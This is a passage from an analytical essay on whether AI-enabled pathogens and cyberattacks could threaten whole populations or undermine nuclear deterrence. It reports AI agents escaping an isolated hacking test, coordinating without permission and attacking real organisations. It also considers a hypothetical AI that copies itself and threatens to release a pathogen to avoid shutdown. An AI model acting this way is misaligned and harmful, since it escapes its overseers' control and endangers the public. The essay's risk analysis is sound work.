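Several diseases could bring humanity closer to extinction than one could if each struck the survivors of the others at random. Twenty diseases that each killed half of the people still alive would reduce 8.2 billion people to about 8,000, as would six that each killed 90%. But the survivors of one disease would include many people who had cut themselves off from everyone else, and the other diseases would probably miss most of them too. This is why RAND thought an attacker would need some way to reach isolated communities.

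An attacker might also combine methods. The RAND researchers suggest that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. They add that a small surviving population could die out later, because it would be much less able to cope with the next disaster.

The stronger argument, though, is that AI could reduce the number of people a programme needs. Past programmes needed many skilled people, most of whom don't want to kill whole populations, and those who do take part might expose the project. If each member has an independent 1% chance per year of exposing it, a team of 100 has only about a 5% chance of staying secret for three years, compared with 86% for a team of five. AI that replaced the other 95 people would therefore remove both a shortage of expertise and one of the main ways governments discover secret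 weapons programmes.

But a group that relied on AI might not be able to keep its plan secret. A company that runs a model can monitor how customers use it, as Anthropic did with the five cases, so it might discover a group that replaced its scientists with a commercial chatbot. No company could monitor the group this way if it ran an equally good model on its own computers. In either case, the group would still need people or robots to do the laboratory work.

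AI that met the CB-2 threshold and could direct an automated laboratory would make this argument much stronger. Even then, one small group would have to succeed at something that large state programmes never attempted, against defenders with similar AI. Extinction is hard to rule out mainly because nobody knows how good such AI might become, and current evidence about novices and chatbots does little to reduce that uncertainty.

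### Screening orders for DNA

Turning a genetic design into a living thing requires physical DNA, which laboratories often order from specialist companies. Those companies can check who the customer is and whether the order matches a known danger. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus. Companies then developed screening voluntarily, and the rules grew in response to a series of events.

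On 5 November 2026 the White House released a stricter policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. The policy doesn't directly bind buyers who receive no federal money. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with DNA manufacturers, had asked Congress to require screening by law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

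Screening works best against known pathogens, because the software can compare an order with their sequences. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that current tools might not detect new sequences designed by AI. The National Academies want researchers to develop AI that could recognise a dangerous design by other means, but describe this as an emerging field.

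Governments could also restrict the design work. A July 2026 White House policy covers plans to make certain dangerous agents that come out of computer research, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. Guerra suggests letting only legitimate scientists use the most easily misused datasets and keeping the rest open. This would slow some useful research, though probably much less than closing whole databases.

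### Surveillance, vaccines and clean air

If an attack happens anyway, early detection matters a great deal. Suppose each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days. Detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier would catch it four rounds sooner, when there were 1/81 as many new cases per round.

For *Infinite Potential* (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely multiplied existing biological threats or changed them completely. But they ranked better surveillance and early warning as the most important need, and these would help in either case.

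Governments can end an epidemic without preventing every infection. If each case would normally infect three people, cutting transmission by more than two thirds makes the outbreak shrink. Halving transmission throughout the epidemic would reduce deaths in the earlier example only from 77 million to about 48 million. To make the outbreak shrink, a vaccine that completely blocked transmission would have to reach just over two thirds of the population before most people had caught the disease.

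The AI tools that worry biosecurity experts are often the same ones that can help design vaccines and treatments. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios reports that the company does not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines while preventing misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic, the Hindustan Times reports.

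RAND's August 2026 study recommends nine measures to restrict dangerous information and materials, detect misuse and prepare for an outbreak. It also treats preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain if the disease won't spread far.

AI won't speed up every part of the response equally. A vaccine designed in a day would still need safety trials and mass production before it could reach billions of people. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at physical ways to protect civilians. Good masks and filtered air can work against an unidentified airborne disease, but only if people already have them when it arrives.

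## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks threaten whole populations?

A cyberattack could kill large numbers of people by cutting off their heat, water, food or medical care. AI already makes it easier to break into the computer systems that run these services, and it may make it easier to attack hundreds of them at once. AI does much less to stop engineers from restoring them. Past disasters suggest that a very large attack could kill thousands of people, or hundreds of thousands if the power stayed off for months. There is very little evidence that one would kill most of a country's population.

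*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes AI-enhanced cyberattacks as potentially deadly for the billions of people who rely on critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety argues in its newsletter that AI able to carry out entire attacks on such infrastructure without human help could be a "new superweapon", threatening harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons.

### From a break-in to mass deaths

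To cause deaths on that scale, an attacker would have to do all of the following:

- break into the networks of the companies that run the equipment;
- take control of physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers;
- cause damage that staff can't quickly repair or work around by hand;
- do this to many different systems at about the same time;
- keep food, water, heat or medical care from people for long enough to kill them.

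AI helps attackers most with breaking into computer systems. By the end of 2026, the best models could take over a well-protected simulated company in hours. Controlling physical equipment is harder, though AI is starting to help there too. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that American agencies have warned that attackers are using AI to write malicious software for the small computers that run pumps and other machinery. They said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required".

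But some of these attacks still fail at the controls. In January 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude against a Mexican water utility and found its monitoring screens but couldn't get into the controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The study, by the cybersecurity company Frenos, found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of simulations, compared with 36% for the best model that anyone can download. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

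AI can also help an attacker choose which equipment to damage, but it can't make a broken transformer harder to replace or change how long people can live without food.

### What hackers have done so far

In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026). It was the first cyberattack publicly confirmed to have caused a power cut, and CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* attributes it to the Russian state. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, a 2019 review by Weiss and Weiss, says the first attack did little damage because the Ukrainian grid wasn't fully automated.

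NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread much more widely. It got in through an update to popular accounting software, then wiped computers at companies around the world. American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. Such totals are uncertain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which includes NotPetya among 13 high-impact attacks, notes that companies may overestimate their losses because some of the lost revenue only moves elsewhere, while losses further along the supply chain are easy to miss.

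In July 2026 hackers linked to Iran reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days, without affecting the country's electricity supply. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* also reports that attacks on water systems in 12 US states around the same time caused some flooding and low water pressure, and that some authorities told residents to boil their water. More than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota. World Israel News' *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (2026) reports that some utilities had to switch to manual control.

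A national catastrophe would require a far larger blackout than Ukraine's in 2015. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, or about 700 million person-days without power. Even if every affected customer in Ukraine had lost power for the full six hours, the total would have been about 56,000 customer-days, so GovAI is right that the gap is about ten-thousandfold.

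### How many people die in a blackout?

The best evidence on deaths comes from blackouts that hackers didn't cause.

| Event | People affected | Duration | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, April 2025 | About 45 million | About 10 hours | About 167 |
| Texas, February 2021 | Millions | Days | 246 confirmed |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | About 3.3 million | Months in some places | About 2,975 |

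*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared actual deaths with the number a model predicted for a normal week. It found about 167 extra deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after the blackout (range 28 to 300), and no clear increase in Portugal. The authorities had confirmed only seven deaths in Spain, so official counts can miss most of the harm. But the increase in Spain had largely disappeared by the end of the week, perhaps because some of the people who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway. An earlier estimate of 147 extra deaths, in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), was not statistically significant.

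The Texas blackout came during a severe freeze. Of the 246 reported deaths, 161 were from the cold, 19 were from carbon monoxide, and 25 were from existing illnesses that got worse, for instance when people couldn't get dialysis or oxygen (Insurance Journal, 2022). The true toll may be much higher. When the official count was 151, BuzzFeed estimated that four or five times as many people had died, or roughly 600 to 750 (The Texas Tribune, 2022).

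With or without AI, an attacker could choose to strike in dangerous weather. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) modeled New York's grid and found that a heatwave nearly tripled the peak power shortfall from a cyberattack, from 253 to 722 megawatts.

In GovAI's scenario, a blackout affecting 100 million people would kill about 6,000 if people died at the Spanish rate for a whole week. The later days would probably be deadlier, as hospital generators ran out of fuel and water pumps stopped. A toll ten times higher would be 60,000, or about 0.02% of Americans.

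Puerto Rico is a better guide to a very long blackout. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Hurricane Maria, which left parts of the island without electricity for months, as an analogy for an AI system disabling American infrastructure. The government estimated that 2,975 people died in about six months, or 0.09% of the population. The same share of Americans would be about 300,000 people. That figure is too high for a blackout alone, because the storm itself caused some of the Puerto Rican deaths. But the island also received food, fuel and repair crews from the mainland, all of which would be scarce in a nationwide blackout.

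### Attacks on hospitals

Cyberattacks on hospitals already seem to kill people. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?* examines 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. Deaths in hospital rose by 34–38% among patients already there when the attack began, according to the abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). SecureWorld (2024) describes this as an increase from about three deaths per hundred patients to four.

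If attackers disabled every American hospital while 500,000 patients were inside, one extra death per hundred patients would mean about 5,000 deaths. That estimate may be too low, because a nationwide attack would leave patients with no other hospital to go to. In the attacks that McGlave and colleagues studied, nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who would have gone to the attacked one, and the study found no increase in deaths at those nearby hospitals.

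### Would losing the grid kill 90% of Americans?

Pry (2014), an advocate of protecting the power grid, told Congress that a solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse could kill 90% of Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and overload power lines. People sometimes repeat the 90% figure when discussing cyberattacks, but it was originally about solar storms and electromagnetic pulses.

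The 90% figure seems to come from a novel. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a July 2008 congressional hearing at which Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, in which 90% of the population is dead a year after such a pulse. William Graham, who chaired a government commission on the subject, agreed that this was about right. He reasoned that around 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time, might survive in a mostly rural economy. Former CIA director James Woolsey later cited estimates of two thirds and 90% in testimony reported by Power Magazine. Weiss and Weiss found no published model behind the 90% figure.

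The claim assumes that power stays off across the whole country for about a year, that fuel and transport fail with it, and that little help arrives from abroad. Under those conditions, a huge death toll is plausible. Less than 2% of Americans live on farms, and the farms depend on fuel and electric pumps. The United States fed about 50 million people without a grid in 1880, but Lowell Wood, another member of Graham's commission, pointed out that the country no longer has the horses and mules it used then.

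A total blackout lasting a year is much less likely. The main reason to worry is large transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again afterward. Weiss and Weiss report that most are custom-built, that an American-made one takes one to two years to arrive, and that the world makes fewer than 100 a year. In one simulation, a severe solar storm damaged more than 300. Replacing that many would take at least three years, even if the United States got every new one made in the world.

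Engineers disagree about whether so many transformers would fail. A 2010 study by the consultancy Metatech found that a single electromagnetic pulse would collapse the entire American grid, while a 2017 study by the power industry's research institute found that it would damage only a few scattered transformers. Critics said the industry study underestimated the pulse. The Space Review argues that parts of the grid without damaged equipment could probably restart after a short outage. Engineers could then supply water pumps, refineries and hospitals first, which would save many lives long before everyone had power again.

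A year-long blackout would be harder to cause with a cyberattack than with an electromagnetic pulse. One pulse can affect half a continent, but a hacker has to gain control of each system and find a way to make its equipment damage itself. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what AI-enabled hackers could do.

### AI agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other without permission and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover its agents' likely role until a week later.

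That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations, so a developer could cause a serious incident without meaning to. The delay at OpenAI is also worrying, because a developer that took a week to notice an attack couldn't stop one on a power grid. But in these cases the agents harmed computer systems and data, and none of them shut off power or water. Seven hundred agents sharing what they learn about one company also have an easier task than agents attacking a hundred utilities with different equipment.

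### Attacking many targets at once

GovAI found that the main obstacle to the $100 billion attack it studied was coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical problem. This is the strongest reason to think AI could make such an attack easier, since one person can run many copies of a model.

Suppose a team of ten needs three months to prepare an attack on one utility. Preparing 100 such attacks would take 250 person-years. If AI did 90% of the work, 25 people could prepare them all in a year.

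An attacker also doesn't need every attempt to succeed. Fortune (2015) describes a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's in which hackers cut power to 93 million people across 15 states. CFR, an American think tank, notes that only 10% of the targeted generators had to fail. If hackers tried to disable 500 generators and had an independent 10% chance with each, they would have about a 98% chance of disabling at least 37. A disarming first strike leaves much less room for failure, because a single surviving submarine can ruin it.

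But attacking more targets also creates more chances for somebody to notice the intruder. If each of 100 utilities had a 2% chance of discovering the intruder before the attack, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did, and it could warn the others.

The groups most able to carry out such an attack may not want to. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to, but that fear of retaliation discourages them outside a war. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a state-level attacker that wants to be able to black out about a million customers, enough to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. A less capable group that wanted mass deaths would have less reason for restraint. But GovAI argues that AI that could enable such a group to carry out a $100 billion grid attack would probably also pose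 more serious risks in other areas.

### Shared software, manual control and faster patches

Power plants use varied equipment, so an attacker's best way to reach many of them is through software they share. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* counts more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids in the continental United States. A flaw in one brand of controller would affect only the plants that use it, but a flaw in a common operating system could affect most plants. Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. Using such a flaw to get into a plant's computers wouldn't automatically give an attacker control of its machinery.

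Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws. Glasswing, a group of 12 technology companies, was set up to fix them before attackers could use them. How much this helps depends on how quickly utilities install the fixes. If half of the utilities still exposed install a fix each week, about 6% remain exposed after four weeks, compared with about 50% if it takes a month for half of them to install it.

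A rushed fix can itself cause a failure, as it can in nuclear command systems. American officials have linked hurried updates to several recent outages, including one that affected air traffic, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which summarises a *Financial Times* analysis.

Manual control doesn't depend on patching, as some American water utilities showed in July. But this protection is shrinking. Weiss and Weiss report that the American power industry spends more than $1.4 billion a year replacing manually operated equipment with computer-controlled systems. Keeping a few manual controls, training staff to use them and storing spare transformers would probably do more to prevent mass deaths than trying to stop every break-in, because these measures also help after a storm or an accident.

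### Compared with nuclear weapons and epidemics

A cyberattack can cut the power suddenly, after what may be months of preparation, but most of the deaths would come later, and people could prevent many of them by restoring services or bringing in supplies. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, destroys a city in seconds, and nobody can undo the damage. A contagious disease spreads from person to person for weeks or months, so it can keep killing after the attacker has stopped.

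Suppose 100 million people lose power and each week engineers reconnect half of those still without it. The outage would total 200 million person-weeks. If nobody were reconnected for a year, it would total 5.2 billion person-weeks, or 26 times as much. Deaths would probably differ by an even larger factor, because people can live for a while on stored food and fuel.

Recovery depends on healthy repair crews, working factories and safe roads. A cyberattack would therefore be much more dangerous during a nuclear war or a severe epidemic, when the people who normally restore power might be dead, ill or unable to reach the equipment.

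## Would threats to whole populations weaken nuclear deterrence?

A pathogen or cyberattack that could kill millions would give states another way to hurt each other, but it wouldn't stop a nuclear-armed victim from retaliating. It would therefore do little to weaken deterrence between nuclear powers, as long as the victim knew who had attacked. An attacker that could stay hidden or had no cities to lose would be much harder to deter. No one is known to have such a weapon today.

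### Killing people doesn't disarm a country

If a disease killed half of all Americans, the submarines on patrol would still have their warheads, and their crews would probably be among the last people to catch it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon recalls Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon thinks that if AI creates more ways to do this, they will "simply add to the condition of mutual hostages that already exists."

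He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A pathogen would give a state another way to bid, but its rival could still threaten to destroy the state's cities.

A severe epidemic could gradually weaken a nuclear force as launch crews and repair staff fell ill. An attacker might release a pathogen and fire its missiles once enough of those personnel were sick. But the victim would then have weeks of warning, and a disarming first strike works best as a surprise.

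### When nobody knows who did it

A government can't punish an attacker it can't identify. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt states to attack if they expect to escape blame. Biological attacks may also be hard to recognize. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003), a study of how biological weapons affect international security, points out that the early symptoms of most of the relevant diseases could be mistaken for those of a natural outbreak.

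Even a small chance of being caught can deter an attacker if the punishment is nuclear. If retaliation would do 100 times as much harm to the attacker as the gain it hopes for, a 2% chance of retaliation makes the expected harm twice that gain. But the victim has to identify the attacker and then be willing to use nuclear weapons on that evidence. If the victim has a 5% chance of identifying the attacker and a 20% chance of then retaliating, the overall chance of retaliation is only 1%, and the expected harm is no greater than the gain.

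The victim could also blame the wrong country. Imagine that a government considers four explanations for an epidemic equally likely: an attack by country A, B or C, or no attack at all. Investigators then find laboratory evidence that points to A. They would have had an 80% chance of finding it if A were guilty and a 10% chance under each of the other explanations. The probability that A is guilty rises to about 73%:

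(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 73%.

That leaves more than one chance in four that retaliation would kill millions of people in an innocent country. If B would have planted the same evidence, and investigators would have had an 80% chance of finding it, the probability that A is guilty is only about 44%.

However, an attacker that stays anonymous is limited in what it can gain. It can weaken a rival in secret, but it can't easily make the rival give up territory without revealing who wants it. Poor attribution therefore makes secret attacks harder to deter, but it doesn't help an attacker much with open blackmail.

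### Attacks that unfold over weeks

A government may have no obvious moment to respond to an epidemic. If 100 people catch a disease and everyone who catches it infects three others five days later, about 73,000 people will catch it in the sixth round of infections, a month after the first cases. The government might spend most of that month working out whether anyone had released the disease deliberately.

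An attacker could also spread a cyber campaign over a long period. Ten blackouts over two years, each killing 500 people, would kill 5,000 in total, but no single blackout would make a threat of nuclear retaliation very believable.

A slow attack also gives the victim time to investigate. A country whose submarines are safe at sea can wait a year for better evidence and still retaliate. But its leaders may no longer be willing to kill millions of people over an attack that has ended, and an attacker might count on that.

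### An attacker with a vaccine

A contagious pathogen could easily spread back to the country that released it, which is a strong reason not to use one. An attacker could try to avoid this by vaccinating its own people first. If each case infected three others, a vaccine that blocked infection 90% of the time would have to reach about 74% of the population to stop the outbreak from growing, or about a billion people in China.

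An attacker would find it difficult to hide a campaign to vaccinate its whole population, and the campaign would help investigators identify the attacker afterwards. Vaccination might also take a long time. Koblentz reports that after six years and more than $250 million, the American military had given the full course of anthrax injections to only 83,000 of its 2.4 million members. Governments vaccinated people against COVID-19 much faster, so a determined attacker could probably do better, and it might disguise the campaign as routine. It could also vaccinate only its leaders and soldiers, but then the epidemic could wreck its economy.

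A vaccine wouldn't protect the attacker from nuclear missiles. It would matter most if the attacker could also hide its role, because a government that expected to escape both the disease and the blame would have little to fear.

### Pathogens as a weak state's deterrent

A country without nuclear weapons might want pathogens to deter a stronger enemy from invading. The best argument for this is cost. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*, biological weapons are generally cheaper and less technically demanding than nuclear ones. Koblentz cites a 1969 United Nations estimate that causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre cost $1 with biological weapons and $800 with nuclear weapons, though he says it is unknown how the estimate was calculated. In 1991 American intelligence put the cost of Iraq's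 biological weapons programme at $100–200 million.

Koblentz nevertheless concludes that biological weapons don't provide the deterrent benefits of nuclear weapons. His doctoral thesis, also called *Pathogens as weapons*, gives three reasons: the weapons' effects are uncertain, defences against them exist, and they rely on secrecy and surprise.

The number of people a biological attack would kill depends partly on the weather and partly on how people respond to the outbreak. A government can't rely on such a weapon for retaliation when it might kill ten thousand people, ten million or nobody. But the threat still has some value, because an invader would have to consider the worst case.

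Secrecy is a more serious problem. A country can parade a missile through its capital without making it much easier to shoot down, but if it reveals which pathogen it has, its enemy can prepare a vaccine. If it reveals nothing, it deters nobody. It could announce that it has a weapon without identifying the pathogen, which might work because vaccines usually protect against only one disease. AI that could design new pathogens would make this threat stronger. But a country with no weapon could make the same announcement, and masks and filtered air could protect an enemy that doesn't know which pathogen to expect.

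By announcing the weapon, the country would also admit to violating the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons but has no system for checking compliance. That could provoke the invasion the weapon was supposed to prevent. Other countries would have good reason to doubt that the weapon was only a deterrent. Iraq said in 1995 that it had developed its biological weapons to deter attack, but UN inspectors found evidence that it had also planned to use them in surprise attacks.

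A government's threat to release a pathogen is less believable in ordinary times because the pathogen could infect its own people. A ruler about to be overthrown might not care about that risk, so the threat could be most believable during an invasion. Fearon suspects that pathogens that harm only the enemy's population would be hard to create because of human genetic variation and the complexity of the immune system.

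Cyberweapons have a similar secrecy problem, since revealing a software flaw lets the other side fix it. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes take years to install a fix. A cyber threat could therefore remain effective for longer after being revealed, and it wouldn't make the attacker's own people ill.

Biological weapons seem a poor substitute for nuclear ones, and a country that already has nuclear weapons gains even less deterrence from biological ones. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 partly because it didn't need them to deter a biological attack, and partly because it worried that more countries would acquire them.

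### Groups with no territory to threaten

Kreps and colleagues collected RAND and Perry World House essays on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power to more people. Fearon expects the second. He thinks terrorists, other small groups and groups with unclear links to governments would pose the greater danger. He is slightly less worried about states using that power because other states can deter them.

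Miles Brundage, another contributor, also expects AI to make cyberwarfare and biological weapons much easier, and fears that competition will lead companies and governments to neglect safety. Sarah Kreps worries more about the period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge how far their rivals have progressed. Their concerns are compatible, since a government could misjudge its rival's progress while both fail to control what terrorists can do.

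Fearon argues that if AI let anyone make a deadly contagious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. If one person in 10 million wanted to, about 820 people would. If only one person in a million had the ability, and ability were unrelated to desire, the chance that any of the 820 had it would be less than 0.1%. If AI gave the ability to one person in a thousand, the chance would be about 56%.

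Nuclear threats would do almost nothing to discourage these people. When Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, its members lived in Japan, and no government was going to bomb Japan to punish them. A nuclear power could threaten a state that sponsored such a group, but it would first have to show that the state was responsible.

### Making the attack likely to fail

Deterrence by denial works by making an attack look unlikely to succeed, so it doesn't require knowing who the attacker is. An essay in War on the Rocks says that denying success to an attacker with biological weapons would require tools that work against many pathogens. Its suggestions include better protective equipment and continuous genetic testing of wastewater around bases and major cities, which could detect an outbreak before people had symptoms.

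Defenders may need more time and money than attackers. Koblentz estimated in 2003 that preparing a pathogen for use as a weapon took two to three years, while developing a vaccine took eight to ten years and $300–400 million. AI may shorten both timelines, so it is hard to say which side will gain more.

Karl Mueller, writing about attacks on AI projects in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that denial works only if attacking isn't cheap. Otherwise an attacker loses little by trying, even when success is very unlikely. If a cyberattack costs $168 (about the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in the British test) and has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000 and have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody catches the attacker or improves the defences in the meantime.

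A group needs materials and weeks of laboratory work for each attempted attack with a pathogen, and the police might find it during that time. Hacking attempts take fewer resources, so denial seems more promising against pathogens than against hacking, as long as obtaining DNA and running a laboratory remain difficult. Against hackers, governments would also need to detect repeated attempts and block the people making them.

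Governments have a common interest in keeping these weapons away from terrorists. Fearon compares this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He expects cooperation to be harder this time because the biological research that could produce weapons also produces medicines, and inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart.

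### An AI system that threatens people

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI system that someone deliberately sets loose, perhaps with instructions to "survive and spread". It could copy itself to scattered data centres, steal money and blackmail opponents. In another scenario, it takes over robots, uses them to release several pathogens, and then, without human help, rebuilds the infrastructure it needs.

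Combining their two scenarios raises the possibility that an AI system would threaten to release a pathogen to avoid being shut down, though they don't argue this. Threatening people might suit the system better than killing them, because it would probably still need people to run power stations.

The threat requires an AI system that has the ability to cause mass deaths and a goal that shutdown would defeat. People would have to believe the threat, and something would have to carry it out after they tried to shut the system down. Otherwise they could turn it off. There is no public evidence of a system that meets all these conditions.

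An AI system with many copies could keep its threat in place even if most of them were shut down. If engineers had a 99% chance of shutting down each of 50 independent copies, their chance of shutting down all 50 would be only about 61%. The system would have something like a second-strike capability, because any remaining copy could still carry out the threat.

Threats of nuclear punishment probably wouldn't deter an AI system that was threatening a country. The system would have no population of its own, and its copies might be running in several countries, including the one it was threatening. A nuclear strike on the data centres there would also kill the people the government wanted to protect. If the system already expected people to shut it down, a threat to destroy it would give it no new reason to hold back.

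In the Modern War Institute essay, Iskander Rehman contrasts AI with the nuclear doomsday machine that people in the Cold War feared might go off by accident. That machine was a crude object with no will of its own. Nuclear security is mostly about controlling people, but AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

A government might offer the system something instead, such as a promise to keep a copy of it. But the system would have to trust the promise, and giving in could encourage other systems to make similar threats. Keeping AI systems away from laboratories and unmonitored computers would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on what they value or believe.

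### What the United States says it would do

The United States has said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that, under the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The Obama administration's 2010 review had not described extreme circumstances this way, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

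The policy has stayed in place through a change of president. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* says the Biden administration's 2022 review also allowed for nuclear first use after a non-nuclear strategic attack on the United States or its allies. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, praised the 2018 policy and said he didn't plan a new formal review. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review". In August Admiral Correll told reporters that the policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons hadn't changed, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

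A pathogen that killed millions of Americans would almost certainly count as a significant strategic attack, but it is unclear whether a blackout that killed 5,000 would. Leaving the boundary vague could discourage attacks just below it, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to believe that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons.

The threat of a nuclear response is hard to believe when the attacker has nuclear weapons too. If a Russian cyberattack killed 60,000 Americans and a nuclear response carried a 10% risk of Russian retaliation that would kill 20 million, responding would kill an average of 2 million Americans. A president would have to think that responding would prevent something even worse. That is easier to imagine after a pathogen has killed 30 million people and the attacker is preparing to release another. The threat is also more believable against a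 country without nuclear weapons, although killing its civilians would still be hard to justify.

According to the Arms Control Association (2026), Colby wants to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional wars in which American survival isn't at stake. These would be smaller nuclear responses that better match the American interests involved. They might also make a threat more believable after a limited cyberattack, but they wouldn't help a president who didn't know whom to attack, and the other side could still respond with a larger strike.

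The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Colby also wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation. Supporters of damage limitation would expect this to make American nuclear threats less believable. The effect would probably be small against Russia, which could do unacceptable damage either way.

### Could superintelligence bypass nuclear weapons?

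In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence would give the country that has it a decisive military advantage. In one version of this view, the leader could defeat its rivals through economic pressure, propaganda and cyberattacks without having to find any of their submarines, leaving their nuclear weapons intact but useless.

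Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, leaving rivals at the leading country's mercy.

On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies might partly get around nuclear weapons. But he calls the record of coercing nuclear-armed states with sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks "extremely mixed", and says even that is generous. North Korea has resisted pressure from the far richer United States and South Korea. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. Winter-Levy adds that the United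 States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents, who had no nuclear weapons.

A country facing the sudden destruction of its infrastructure could treat the attack as a threat to its survival and respond with nuclear weapons. The leading country would have to weigh that risk before using its cyberweapon, so subnuclear dominance might be worth much less against Russia than against a country without nuclear weapons.

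Winter-Levy's examples are weaker evidence about superintelligence that could change what people want. A leader persuaded to give up territory won't threaten nuclear war to keep it. Fearon concedes that nuclear deterrence couldn't protect against an AI system that could control leaders' minds, but he considers mass mind control fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead.

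Most of his examples also concern demands over matters that governments considered vital. A country with superintelligence might leave those matters alone and instead take over its rival's export markets, win away its allies and hire its best scientists. None of these losses would be worth a nuclear war. A nuclear-armed country could keep its territory and government for decades while losing most of its influence.
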